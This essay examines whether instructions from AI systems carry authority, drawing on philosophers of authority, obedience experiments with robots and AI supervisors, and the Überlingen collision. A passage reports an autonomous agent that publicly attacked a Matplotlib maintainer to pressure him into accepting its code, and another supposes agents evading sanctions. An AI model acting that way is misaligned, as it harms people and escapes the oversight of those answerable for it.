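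Mark Murphy, in *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), doubts that God has authority over everyone simply by being God. Even if people always have decisive reason to do what a perfect being commands, it doesn't follow that the command gives them that reason. Murphy concludes that people come under God's authority by submitting to it, which he thinks they have good reason to do. If he is right, submission can give authority to someone who can't be held to account. But the case for submitting depends on God's perfection, and nobody has comparable grounds for submitting to an AI system.

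Robert Adams holds that moral obligations consist in the commands of a loving God, so he has to address the story in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), he presents it as a conflict between three claims: that what God commands is not wrong, that God has commanded Abraham to kill his son, and that killing his son is wrong. Adams thinks a modern person facing this conflict should nearly always give up the claim that God issued the command. On his theory, the commander's goodness matters in the way accountability matters elsewhere, so a powerful being that commanded cruelty for its own sake would not create an obligation.

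Kant reached a similar conclusion in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798) without basing morality on God's commands. He thought Abraham should have replied that he was certain he ought not to kill his son, but could never be certain that the voice was God's. *Three Perspectives on Abraham's Defense against Kant's Charge of Immoral Conduct* (Palmquist and Rudisill, 2009) goes on to defend Abraham, but it explains Kant's doubt by comparing two railway tracks, one a thousand miles long and the other infinite. To someone standing between them, both shrink to a point in the distance, and he cannot tell by looking which is which. In the same way, a person can tell that a voice is far greater than any human one but not that it is infinite.

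If God never commands a wrong act, Abraham's confidence that God is speaking and his confidence that the killing is wrong can't add up to more than 100%. If he is 99% sure that the killing is wrong, he can be at most 1% sure that the voice is God's, and vice versa. Kant therefore has to justify trusting the moral belief over the belief about the voice. He argues that people know the moral law through their own reason, but would have to recognise God through their senses, which can't do it. Someone who thinks that revelation can be as certain as morality will not accept this.

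Kant made the same point in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* about an inquisitor who is about to condemn a heretic to death. *What Did Abraham Actually Know?*, a commentary from the Jewish Theological Seminary, quotes him asking whether anyone could be convinced enough of a revealed doctrine to kill a person on that basis. A person therefore needs more confidence in a source when obeying it would do more harm.

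Part of Kant's argument also applies to a message on the porter's screen. The porter can find out whether his supervisor sent it, whereas Abraham could not find out whose voice he heard, so Kant's claim that certainty is impossible does not apply. Supervisors also sometimes give wrongful orders, so a wrongful order might be genuine. But its wrongness is still evidence that it is forged. Suppose that 1,000 of every million messages are forged, that half of the forgeries order something clearly wrong, and that one in 10,000 genuine messages does too. Then about 600 of the million messages order something clearly wrong, and 500 of those are forged. If the porter receives one of the 100 genuine ones, learning that his supervisor sent it doesn't make the act right.

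The reasoning helps only with instructions that are obviously wrong. If an instruction on the screen is to put a pallet in the freezer, the porter has no moral certainty that it is wrong, and whether he should follow it depends mostly on who or what gave it.

### Why the people who give orders should answer for them

Stephen Darwall defends the first premise most directly. In his example of the sergeant and the private, a valid order makes the private answerable to the sergeant, but the premise also requires the sergeant to be answerable to the private. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall argues for this from what the sergeant takes for granted in giving an order. By ordering the private instead of using force, the sergeant expects him to see that the order is valid and to act for that reason. The sergeant therefore treats the private as someone who can judge claims and hold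 himself to them, and Darwall thinks that anyone with this ability also has the standing to make claims in return. The private can't demand a justification for every push-up, but he can complain if the sergeant humiliates him.

Giving an order may not commit the speaker to so much. A slaveholder may expect obedience, and even blame a slave who refuses, while denying that the slave has any claim on him. Darwall would say that the slaveholder relies on an ability the slave has while denying that ability's moral importance. Others would say that the slaveholder is monstrous but consistent. A scheduling program's instructions may rest on no assumptions about anyone, so Darwall can't accuse the program of inconsistency and can say only that it isn't making a demand.

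Philip Pettit's argument in *Republicanism* (1997) is based on freedom. He considers a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit calls this domination because the slave can do as he likes only while the master lets him, and the master could change his mind. Ending the domination would take a check on the master that the slave could rely on. By the same reasoning, a company that can cancel porters' shifts at will, with no explanation or appeal, dominates them even in a year when it cancels none.

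The philosopher Seth Lazar shares the concern but doesn't adopt Pettit's view of freedom. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) objects that nobody could remove every possibility of arbitrary interference, and that it would be undesirable to try. Lazar instead says that people are less free when they face a greater risk of wrongful interference. On this view, an appeals process that makes wrongful cancellations rare would restore much of the porters' freedom, even if a determined manager could get round it.

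Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), thinks that much of what people resent in being ruled is being placed beneath another person. On his view, a manager's power over a porter is less objectionable if it is limited to the warehouse and if the manager has to answer to the people under her. If a scheduling program directs the porters, they can make this complaint against whoever controls it. If nobody controls it, they have no human superior to complain about, and some may prefer a program to a bullying foreman. Pettit's argument has a similar limit, because he thinks only an agent can dominate people. A simple scheduler is not an agent, though an autonomous one might be.

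In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody". Political thinkers had traditionally defined tyranny as government that does not have to account for itself, and by that definition she thought rule by nobody was the most tyrannical kind, because its subjects have no one to ask for an account. She also thought that people's inability to find anyone responsible was helping to cause the unrest of her time. Her argument doesn't prove that such a system lacks authority, but it does explain why having no human superior is little comfort, since a porter with a bad foreman can at least argue with him and may sometimes change his mind.

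In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar turns these concerns into a test of what power is for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built a system that let phones warn people who had been near someone infected. They chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed into the contact tracing that health workers did by hand. Lazar thinks that even if this was the right balance, the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, because the right to govern people has to come from the people governed, through democratic procedures.

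Those people must also be able to tell that they have given it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 residents at random as special litter constables. The computer notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them tells a passer-by to pick up litter that she did not drop. The town did appoint him, but he can't show it, and Lazar concludes that he has given her no reason to obey.

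On Lazar's view the constable has no authority, but one might reply that he has it and she merely has a good excuse for ignoring him. If the town finds proof of his appointment a week later, the reply implies that she disobeyed a constable without being to blame, while Lazar's view implies that there was nothing to disobey. Lazar's view seems better for this case, because a town that appoints constables whom nobody can recognise has not really changed what its residents owe one another. An instruction from a genuine principal who keeps himself hidden has the same defect.

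For Lazar, an explanation must let any reasonably competent citizen work out whether the right people are using the power in the right way. It doesn't have to account for every calculation inside a machine. It may cover a whole system instead of each decision, and it should include a record that traces a decision step by step back to the public that authorised it. One objection is that human officials can't really explain their decisions either, since they often make up their reasons afterwards. Lazar answers that an institution can still show which procedure its officials followed, what evidence they used and who authorised them. People can keep the same records for a machine.

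Lazar also considers the objection that good results matter more than explanations. He answers that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator, because they ought to be one another's equals and to govern themselves. This answer is convincing for a tax office or a platform that decides what billions of people read. It is less convincing for the porter, who took the job and can leave it, and whose fellow porters never elected the supervisor. Lazar says the standards vary with the stakes and the institution. He accepts that unaccountable power may be justified in a grave emergency if there is no other way to prevent the harm. The AI voice in the burning cabin could be such a case, but he would say the objection to its power remains even though the danger outweighs it.

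### Whether a machine could answer for itself

Corporations challenge the second premise because they are not human, yet courts hear claims against them and make them pay. List (2021) compares corporations with AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Both can have goals, represent the world and act on it, and he suggests that a corporation is in effect an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

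According to List, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, has the information those judgments require, and controls what it chooses. Many companies meet these conditions through ethics committees and compliance departments. Outsiders can raise a moral objection with such a company and get a reply that addresses it. List sees no reason why an agent running on electronic hardware couldn't meet the conditions too, though he thought in 2021 that AI systems were still far from doing so. AI systems in 2026 can discuss right and wrong fluently, but it is harder to tell whether the judgments they express guide their behaviour.

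Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the comparison between corporations and AI agents because they think the two differ too much for one to be a model for the other. List grants that people make up a corporation, whereas they usually only design an AI system and start it running. He also says that a company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its members can. An AI system would then have to do so in some other way, which he thinks is possible.

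This difference affects whether sanctions work. Fines work on corporations because shareholders lose money and managers lose bonuses, and these people then change what the company does. This is so even though corporations, as the eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor Edward Thurlow is supposed to have said, have neither bodies to punish nor souls to condemn. If a court fined the vaccine program in the porter's warehouse, the money would have to come from an account that someone else had filled, and the program would go on sorting pallets as before unless someone rewrote it.

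It is less clear whether an autonomous agent can be held to account. The prospect of a fine or shutdown might deter it in a sense, if either would stop it from reaching its goal. But the agent would treat the penalty as another obstacle, and finding a safe way to avoid it would serve the goal just as well as obeying. List quotes Robert Sparrow, who wrote about autonomous weapons in 2007 and argued that nobody can punish a machine, because punishment has to make its object suffer. By that standard, nobody can punish a corporation either, except through its members.

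Repair is easier, at least when money is enough. List proposes that regulators require assets or insurance for AI systems in high-stakes settings, so that the system or its legal representatives can pay compensation. An agent can also undo some harms itself, by reinstating a cancelled shift or taking down a false accusation. A machine can carry out repair if repair means only that the injured person gets back what he lost.

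In *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, published in Undark in 2026, the intensive-care doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi says he thinks responsibility includes living with what remains after an act, which an AI agent can't do. Doctors sometimes make a justified decision that still fails someone, and feel afterwards that they have something to answer for, which ethicists call moral residue. An AI agent can produce reasons and imitate regret, but in Schiavi's view it can't truly bear a sanction, repair damage, apologise or ask forgiveness.

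He overstates his point about repair, since an agent that reinstates the porter's shift has repaired something. His point about apology is stronger. Someone who apologises admits the wrong, accepts blame for it and promises not to do it again. A program can print words to that effect, and its operator can store a rule that stops it repeating the mistake. If the porter only wants to avoid a repeat, he may care more about the rule than the words. But if he wants whoever wronged him to be sorry, the rule is no substitute, and nobody has shown that current systems can be sorry. A company's apology raises the same doubt, though some of the people who speak for it may mean what they say.

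The second premise is therefore false if answering means producing an explanation or paying compensation, but it is probably true of existing systems if answering means accepting blame. That is enough to show that an AI system's relation to the porter differs from the sergeant's relation to the private in Darwall's example. Someone may still answer for the system's instructions.

### The person behind the machine

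Schiavi discusses a case in which there was a person responsible for an autonomous agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code that the agent had submitted. The agent then researched him and published an article attacking him as prejudiced, apparently to shame him into accepting the code. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and told him that it had acted with little oversight. Shambaugh got an explanation of sorts, but he could not easily sanction someone whose name he didn't know, or claim damages from them.

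Schiavi proposes that every agent that acts in public should have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorised what it may do, can stop it at any time, and answers for it even when it goes beyond its limits. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes similarly says that an overseer can represent a bridge, but that the overseer's authority comes from the bridge's owners or governors, because a bridge can't authorise anyone. A named person would give the porter someone to ask, and would turn most instructions from agents into ordinary delegated ones.

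But the person named must have real control. List would allow people to take over an AI system's liability by prior arrangement if the system isn't fit to be responsible itself. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that this fills the gap only where there is an independent reason to hold those people responsible. Writing about weapons, Sparrow similarly objected that it would be unfair to hold an officer entirely responsible for what he could not control. If a company lists a junior clerk as the human-of-record for its scheduler, and the clerk can neither read its settings nor change a shift, the porter has somebody to blame but is no closer to getting an answer.

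A person can have full control, and be accountable for how they use it, and still have no right to give an order. For example, the firm that supplies the forklift program might publish its director's telephone number, explain every route, and pay promptly for accidents. It would be fully accountable, but it would still have no right to order the porters to work on Sunday, because nobody gave it that power. Lazar makes this point about the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He finds its procedures impeccable and its decisions often reasonable, but thinks it has no authority to govern, because Facebook created it on its own initiative.

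An agent could even provide explanations and compensation when no person is responsible for it. Its owner might have died, leaving it a full log of its decisions and an account that automatically pays anyone it harms. If the agent told the porter to move the boxes out of the corridor and he hurt his back, he could read why it chose him and receive his lost wages. He still would have had no duty to move the boxes, because the owner never had the right to direct him and so could not pass that right on to the agent.

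## How people respond to orders from machines in experiments

A porter may obey a message on a screen telling him to move boxes even if he has no duty to, perhaps because the message looks official or because the other porters obey their screens. The message then has de facto authority, which depends only on what people do, so psychologists can measure it in a laboratory. Their findings about machines look inconsistent at first. In one experiment, people were as willing to give electric shocks when a robot told them to as when a professor did. In others, people gave up on a dull task much sooner when a robot urged them to continue than when a person did.

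### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public, mostly at Yale University, for what they thought was a study of learning. Each had to act as a teacher, giving a learner an electric shock for every mistake and raising the voltage each time. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In the standard version he screamed in the next room while an experimenter told the teacher to carry on, and 25 of 40 teachers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

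Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants in those versions, 323 (43.6%) went that far. But the rate varied widely between versions, as this selection shows.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks and the participant only reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
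| Standard version | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and puts another apparent participant in charge | 11 of 20 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Another apparent participant, not in charge, suggests the voltage | 4 of 20 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 |
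| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

The strongest influence was whether anyone told the teachers to increase the shocks. When they could choose the voltage themselves, only one person went to the maximum. Other people's refusal had the next largest effect. When two fellow teachers, played by actors, defied the experimenter, nine out of ten participants stopped too. People also obeyed less when the experimenter was out of the room and when they were close to the learner.

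The experimenter's legitimacy mattered less than textbooks tend to suggest. Milgram moved one version from Yale to an office in Bridgeport, and 19 of 40 people still continued to the highest shock. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting after accounting for other differences between versions. They found somewhat more obedience when an ordinary participant took over from the scientist, though they warn this may be a statistical artifact.

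That finding rests on two groups of 20. In the first, the experimenter put a man who appeared to be another participant in charge before leaving, and 11 people obeyed him to the end. In the second, the man only suggested voltages, and 4 people obeyed to the end. Haslam and colleagues think the second rate was low because nobody gave a direct order. But only the man in the first group had delegated authority, and we can't tell from two small groups which difference mattered. A warehouse scheduling program, like the man in the first group, has usually been put in charge.

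Milgram came closest to having a machine give the orders when he used recorded instructions. Of the 40 people who heard them, 15 continued to 450 volts, but they knew that a scientist had made the recording.

These percentages are a poor guide to how many people would torture a stranger. Many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and tapes show that the experimenter often pressed people harder than his script allowed. Comparisons between versions of the experiment are more useful, but they depend on people having been about equally suspicious in each version. Milgram's notes suggest that some versions were harder to take seriously than others.

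### Robots in the experimenter's place

Researchers can no longer repeat Milgram's full procedure for ethical reasons, so many experiments with robots use tedious tasks instead of electric shocks. In 2013 Cormier and colleagues compared how people reacted when a robot or a person kept them at a tedious task. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants protested against the robot's commands sooner and more often than the person's. In a similar experiment by Geiskkovitch and colleagues, a small humanoid robot acted as the experimenter, and people kept renaming computer files after saying they wanted to stop.

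Haring and colleagues asked 60 civilians to practise finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images until they felt ready for a test. A coach gave them feedback after each image. The first four times someone asked to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practising, with prompts that ended in "it is absolutely essential that you continue with practice". A fifth request ended the experiment, and there was no test. After first asking to move on, people practised for about 22 more minutes if the coach was a person, and about 10 if it was a small humanoid robot (Nao) or a modified disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner (Roomba).

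The researchers then repeated the experiment with 91 US Air Force cadets and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The cadets continued for about 28 minutes with a human coach and for 8 to 11 minutes with the robots. Neither a robot's size nor its resemblance to a person measurably affected how long people continued. The cadets, who were used to a chain of command, did not seem more compliant with robots than the civilians had been. In the civilian experiment, having the coach in the room instead of on a video screen added about four minutes, but with ten people in each group, that result was of borderline statistical significance.

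Nobody did the task without a coach, so we can't tell how much of the ten extra minutes was due to the robot vacuum cleaner. A human experimenter had recruited the participants, introduced the coach and left the room, and Haring and colleagues describe that experimenter as the true authority in the study. Several participants complained afterwards that the coach's feedback hadn't helped them. People may forgive unhelpful advice more easily from a person than from a robot, in which case the gap between the two would be partly about competence.

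Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, returned to simulated shocks. They ended the procedure at the tenth button, or 150 volts, the limit for such studies today. Twenty people took orders from a robot and twenty from a professor, and 18 in each group pressed all ten buttons. The news service Science in Poland reports that the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, while the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

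This experiment leaves open whether robots have as much authority as professors. The groups were so small that the result is compatible with a real difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction. Nearly everyone in both groups obeyed, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The procedure also ends at a third of Milgram's maximum, so it misses anyone who would have refused a later order.

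In 2025 the same three researchers and Magda Franjo published an experiment that did find a gap. Participants changed the extensions of computer files while a person or a humanoid robot called Pepper supervised them, and the supervisor encouraged anyone who paused for more than ten seconds. SWPS University, where the experiment took place, reports that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the person. The university's announcement doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to say how easily chance could explain the gap.

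According to the same announcement, people supervised by the robot took an average of 82 seconds per file and changed 224 files on average, while the others took 23 seconds and changed 355. If everyone had worked at the average speed for the same time, the robot's group would have changed little more than a quarter as many files as the other group, but it changed nearly two thirds as many. A few people who hardly worked at all may have pushed up the robot group's average time. Haring and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who kept practising for a robot were as accurate as those who kept practising for a person. The robot in the file experiment may have failed to hold some workers' attention, while others worked much as usual.

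### An unfair pay cut and a generous donation

Unlike the boring tasks, the instructions tested in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) asked people to harm someone. The paper reports four experiments with 1,701 people. In three of them, participants imagined being a human resources officer who had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a single parent. After they suggested an amount, a supervisor told them to cut the salary by $4,151, saying that single parents take more time off. The supervisor was either an experienced manager called Alex Davie or an AI program called CompNet, and participants read that this supervisor would decide their own promotions and pay. They then made a final recommendation.

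Lanz and colleagues measured how far people moved from their own figure towards the supervisor's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (adopting the supervisor's figure). In the first experiment, with 491 people, the average was 0.31 for the human supervisor and 0.24 for the AI. At those averages, someone who had first suggested a cut of $1,000 would end up at about $1,980 with the human and about $1,760 with the AI. So neither supervisor got much obedience in Milgram's sense. Some of the movement may not have been obedience, because people who have just seen a large number tend to give larger numbers. But both groups saw the same number, so this can't easily explain the gap.

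In the fourth experiment, 320 people set a bonus that they believed their partner would receive, though the researchers paid everyone the full amount. The supervisor told participants to make the bonus only 8 cents because the partner was a single parent of a young child. The scores were 0.40 for the human supervisor and 0.29 for the AI. But participants could also earn a little extra by predicting their partner's performance correctly, and the supervisor presented the 8 cents as a prediction. Someone who lowered the bonus may therefore have been treating the message as evidence rather than as an order, in which case the experiment partly measures epistemic authority.

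Lanz and colleagues suspected that people followed the AI's instruction less closely because they thought it had less of a mind, meaning less ability to plan, think and feel. In the first experiment, participants rated CompNet lower on these abilities, and those who saw more of a mind in their supervisor followed the instruction more closely. To change this perception, the researchers then described one AI as powerful and capable of emotion and gave it a human-sounding voice, and described another as limited and gave it a robotic voice. People saw more of a mind in the first AI, but they followed both equally closely, scoring 0.27 for each AI and 0.37 for a human supervisor.

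The results fit the idea better when the researchers varied the human manager. A manager known for empathy and careful thinking scored 0.42, while one described as lacking both scored 0.26, about the same as the AI's 0.27. This is only partial support, because a manager who can't think things through is also a worse judge of what the company needs. Participants may also have assumed that a human manager had met Jamie and knew something that wasn't in the file. If so, the AI would have had less influence because it seemed to know less, whatever people thought about its mind.

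In the first experiment, people who generally obey their bosses without question seemed to show an especially large gap in obedience between the human and the software supervisor. Their deference to human bosses apparently didn't transfer to software. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of individual differences, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Staff may discount an AI supervisor's good advice as well as its bad orders. *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,642 people in which a supervisor recommended something generous. In one, participants imagined that they had received a bonus of 10,000 yuan and that a member of their team was in sudden financial trouble, and the supervisor recommended giving 5,600 yuan. On a scale where 1 means going as far as the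 supervisor recommended, the average score was 1.02 for a human supervisor and 0.67 for an AI.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to people's worry about what the supervisor will think of them. When participants were told that the supervisor would assess everything they did, including a donation for earthquake victims, the human supervisor scored 0.72 and the AI 0.50. When the supervisor would assess only their work, the scores did not differ significantly. This explanation fits with the one about minds, since people may think that only something with a mind can look down on them. The AI also scored higher when it was presented in a friendlier way. An AI manager called Archie that introduced itself in the first person scored 0.62, compared with 0.42 for one described in the third person.

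Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people give less weight to instructions from AI supervisors than from human ones, whether the instructions are harmful or helpful. If so, a company that replaces a manager with an AI system might find it harder to get its staff to take part in discrimination, and also harder to get them to help a colleague. This effect may offer little protection overall, because software can send an instruction to a thousand people as easily as to ten. Based on the scores from the experiment with bonuses, an AI would need to reach only about 40% more people than a human manager to move the same total amount of money.

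However, people may give less weight to any instruction from an AI supervisor, whether or not it involves a moral question. Neither team tested an ordinary instruction, such as one to file a report by Friday, and participants in the experiments with dull tasks showed a similar reluctance even though nothing moral was at stake.

The two sets of results are also hard to compare because Lanz and colleagues studied instructions about other people's money, whereas Xu and colleagues studied recommendations about the participants' own time, effort and money. Xu and colleagues also recorded only what people said they would do, and it costs nothing to give away an imaginary bonus. The symmetry may not hold for AI advisers in general either. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality*, a research review by Guo, Su and colleagues, concludes that immoral suggestions from an AI can lead people to deceive, while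 moral advice from one doesn't necessarily make them more honest. This could be true even if people always follow an AI less than a human, because a bad suggestion from an AI might still have more effect than no suggestion.

### Why the results differ

People seem to follow machines most readily when they think the machine has information they lack. Robinette and colleagues (2016) studied whether people would follow a robot out of a building in a simulated fire. According to Science in Poland's account of such research, most people followed a robot even when it directed them to a dark room with no visible exit. Someone in an unfamiliar building during an alarm has little information or time, and may reasonably assume that whoever installed the robot gave it a map. A human resources officer who reads that single parents deserve a larger pay cut has no such reason to defer, because she can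 judge the argument for herself.

The effort involved may matter too. Pressing ten buttons takes a few minutes, while searching radar images or renaming hundreds of files gives people time to get bored and question why they are obeying a robot. This might explain why a robot was as effective as a professor at getting people to give shocks, but less effective at getting them to rename files. That is only a guess, because no experiment has varied only the task.

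A robot's body and appearance seem to matter less than one might expect. Baxter's height didn't help it, and a human-sounding voice didn't help the AI supervisor in the pay experiment. Archie's first-person introduction did help, but it changed how the AI addressed people rather than its appearance.

In all of these experiments, participants knew that researchers had invited them and chosen the machine. Someone who obeyed the robot could assume that a university had approved its orders and that somebody would step in if things went wrong. The experiments are therefore mostly evidence about delegated authority. They are much weaker evidence of what a porter would do if he got a message from an agent and couldn't tell who it was acting for. He might ignore the message, or he might wrongly assume that the agent was acting for his employer and obey as usual.

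### Studying refusal

Researchers can learn little about people who disobey from an experiment in which nearly everyone obeys. In the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar's own research, only 27 of about 800 volunteers had disobeyed her orders to give someone a shock. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) describes a method designed to produce more refusals without deceiving people about the shocks. Caspar recruited 180 volunteers in pairs. One of each pair received real, mildly painful shocks on the hand while the other watched on a screen and heard orders through headphones, and they swapped places halfway through. Of the 96 orders, 64 were to give a shock.

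This time 108 people said they had deliberately disobeyed at least some of the orders. People refused less often when Caspar gave them a reason for the experiment or paid them for each shock. Those who heard no reason refused 43% of the orders to give a shock, while those told, as a pretext, that the experiment would help to interpret brain recordings refused 20%. People who earned nothing for a shock refused 45% of the time, and those who earned five cents refused 25%. Of 70 obedient volunteers who explained themselves, 31 mentioned helping science and 31 mentioned respect for authority.

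The orders in the headphones were recordings, but the volunteers believed that the experimenter was speaking to them from another room. The same set-up could therefore compare obedience to a human voice with obedience to a voice that people know is an AI's, with real pain and many decisions from each person. But the shocks would still be mild, and both people would have agreed to them and would take turns giving them. Caspar says she has little evidence so far that behaviour in her laboratory predicts obedience in real life. The experiments with robots and AI supervisors have the same weakness. None of them shows how people would respond if a machine told them to do serious and lasting harm, or if they had taken its instructions every day for a year.

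Caspar's finding about reasons matters for newer AI systems because most of the machines in these experiments couldn't give reasons beyond a script. Haring's coaches ignored questions for which they had no prepared answer, and CompNet sent everyone the same message. The work by Cormier's and Haring's teams predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The paper by Lanz and colleagues appeared less than four months later. Xu and colleagues submitted their paper, in which the supervisors sent a single fixed recommendation, in January 2024. A supervisor built on a current language model could ask a worker why he was hesitating, answer his objection and give a plausible purpose for the task. That might well make people more obedient than they were to the scripted machines. But people who use chatbots every day have also seen them make confident mistakes, which could make these users quicker to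 refuse.

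## When people should follow the machine

In many of those experiments, people gave a machine's instruction less weight than a person's. This can be a serious mistake. On 1 July 2002, an aircraft crew flying over the German town of Überlingen received an instruction to climb from their collision warning system and an instruction to descend from an air traffic controller. They followed the controller and collided with another aircraft, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

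### The collision over Überlingen

A Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Just after half past eleven at night, they were approaching each other at right angles at about 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident bureau (BFU), describes how little help the controller had. His colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, so the visual collision alert on his screen was unavailable. The direct telephone lines were also down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to ring him. Meanwhile, he was guiding a late Airbus towards Friedrichshafen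 from a second workstation.

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), known internationally as ACAS. It first calls out "traffic" when another aircraft may come too close. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS calls out "traffic" in both cockpits |
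| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and both start to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says to climb, and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller is dealing with the Airbus and doesn't hear |
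| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot speaks up again |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The copilot had no assigned duties on that flight, because an instructor had taken command, and nobody took up his objection. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The pilots could see the Boeing's lights, but in the dark they could not judge its height or how fast it was approaching.

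The BFU thought the captain's decision was understandable from his point of view. He probably trusted controllers, may have doubted that TCAS entitled him to disobey one, and may not have known that TCAS would be telling the other aircraft to descend. The BFU also believed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

TCAS sends out a radio signal, and the other aircraft's transponder replies with its altitude. TCAS uses the replies to locate the other aircraft and recalculates every second how long remains until the two are closest. At the altitude of this collision, it calls out "traffic" about 48 seconds before that point and issues an advisory at about 35 seconds. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The Boeing was about 50 feet lower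 than the Tupolev, so its crew got "descend" to keep the two paths from crossing.

The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the collision. If the Boeing's crew had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed roughly that far beneath them. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the gap would have been about 1,800 feet, because the Boeing would have descended 1,100 feet and the Tupolev would have climbed about 700 feet at the rate TCAS requires. These are rough estimates based on the recorded heights, but they show that the planes collided only because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other moved against it.

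Partial obedience can therefore be worse than none. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* explains that the system's logic fails completely if one pilot climbs when TCAS has told him to descend. Staying level is less dangerous, since the other aircraft can still move away.

TCAS could not prevent the collision either. It can reverse its advisories if a crew goes the wrong way, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending at almost the same height, so they never met that condition. When the Boeing's pilots obeyed the instruction to descend faster, they came closer to the Tupolev's height.

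### The rule that followed

On the night of the collision, pilots had no clear rule for a conflict between TCAS and a controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had warned against moving opposite to an advisory, but the warning was in a volume of mostly technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory but also ranked controllers' instructions among the most important protections against collision. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first.

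The BFU listed these unclear and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident. Three months after the accident, it urged ICAO to require pilots to follow advisories whatever a controller told them. ICAO's procedures now require this, according to *ACAS*, a guide for controllers. In the UK Civil Aviation Authority's version, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

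TCAS also has more recent information than the controller, which FlightGlobal gives as the reason for trusting it first, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In Zurich the radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent became visible on the controller's screen only eight seconds before the collision. Pilots can't safely rely on their own eyes instead, because they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *ACAS II* warned that some crews might read their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they saw.

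Pilots remain responsible when they obey TCAS. The CAA's *SERA.3201 General* still requires the pilot in command to take whatever action will best avert a collision. The rule that pilots must obey TCAS nevertheless works much as Raz thought authoritative instructions should, although the duty comes from the regulators, not from TCAS.

### When freedom to override costs more than it saves

The argument for obeying TCAS is unusually strong because pilots need to coordinate. But obeying a machine can be better even when coordination isn't needed, as with the porter sorting vaccines. Whether it is better depends on how well people can tell the machine's wrong instructions from its correct ones, and on how much harm results from following a wrong instruction or ignoring a correct one.

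Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators disagree with a machine 1,000 times and the machine is right in 900 of those cases. If they must always comply, they make 100 errors. If they are free to override, they reject 60 of the machine's 100 wrong instructions, but also 240 of its 900 correct ones. They then make 280 errors, 40 by following wrong instructions and 240 by rejecting correct ones. Strict compliance is much better here, even though operators who are free to override catch most of the machine's mistakes.

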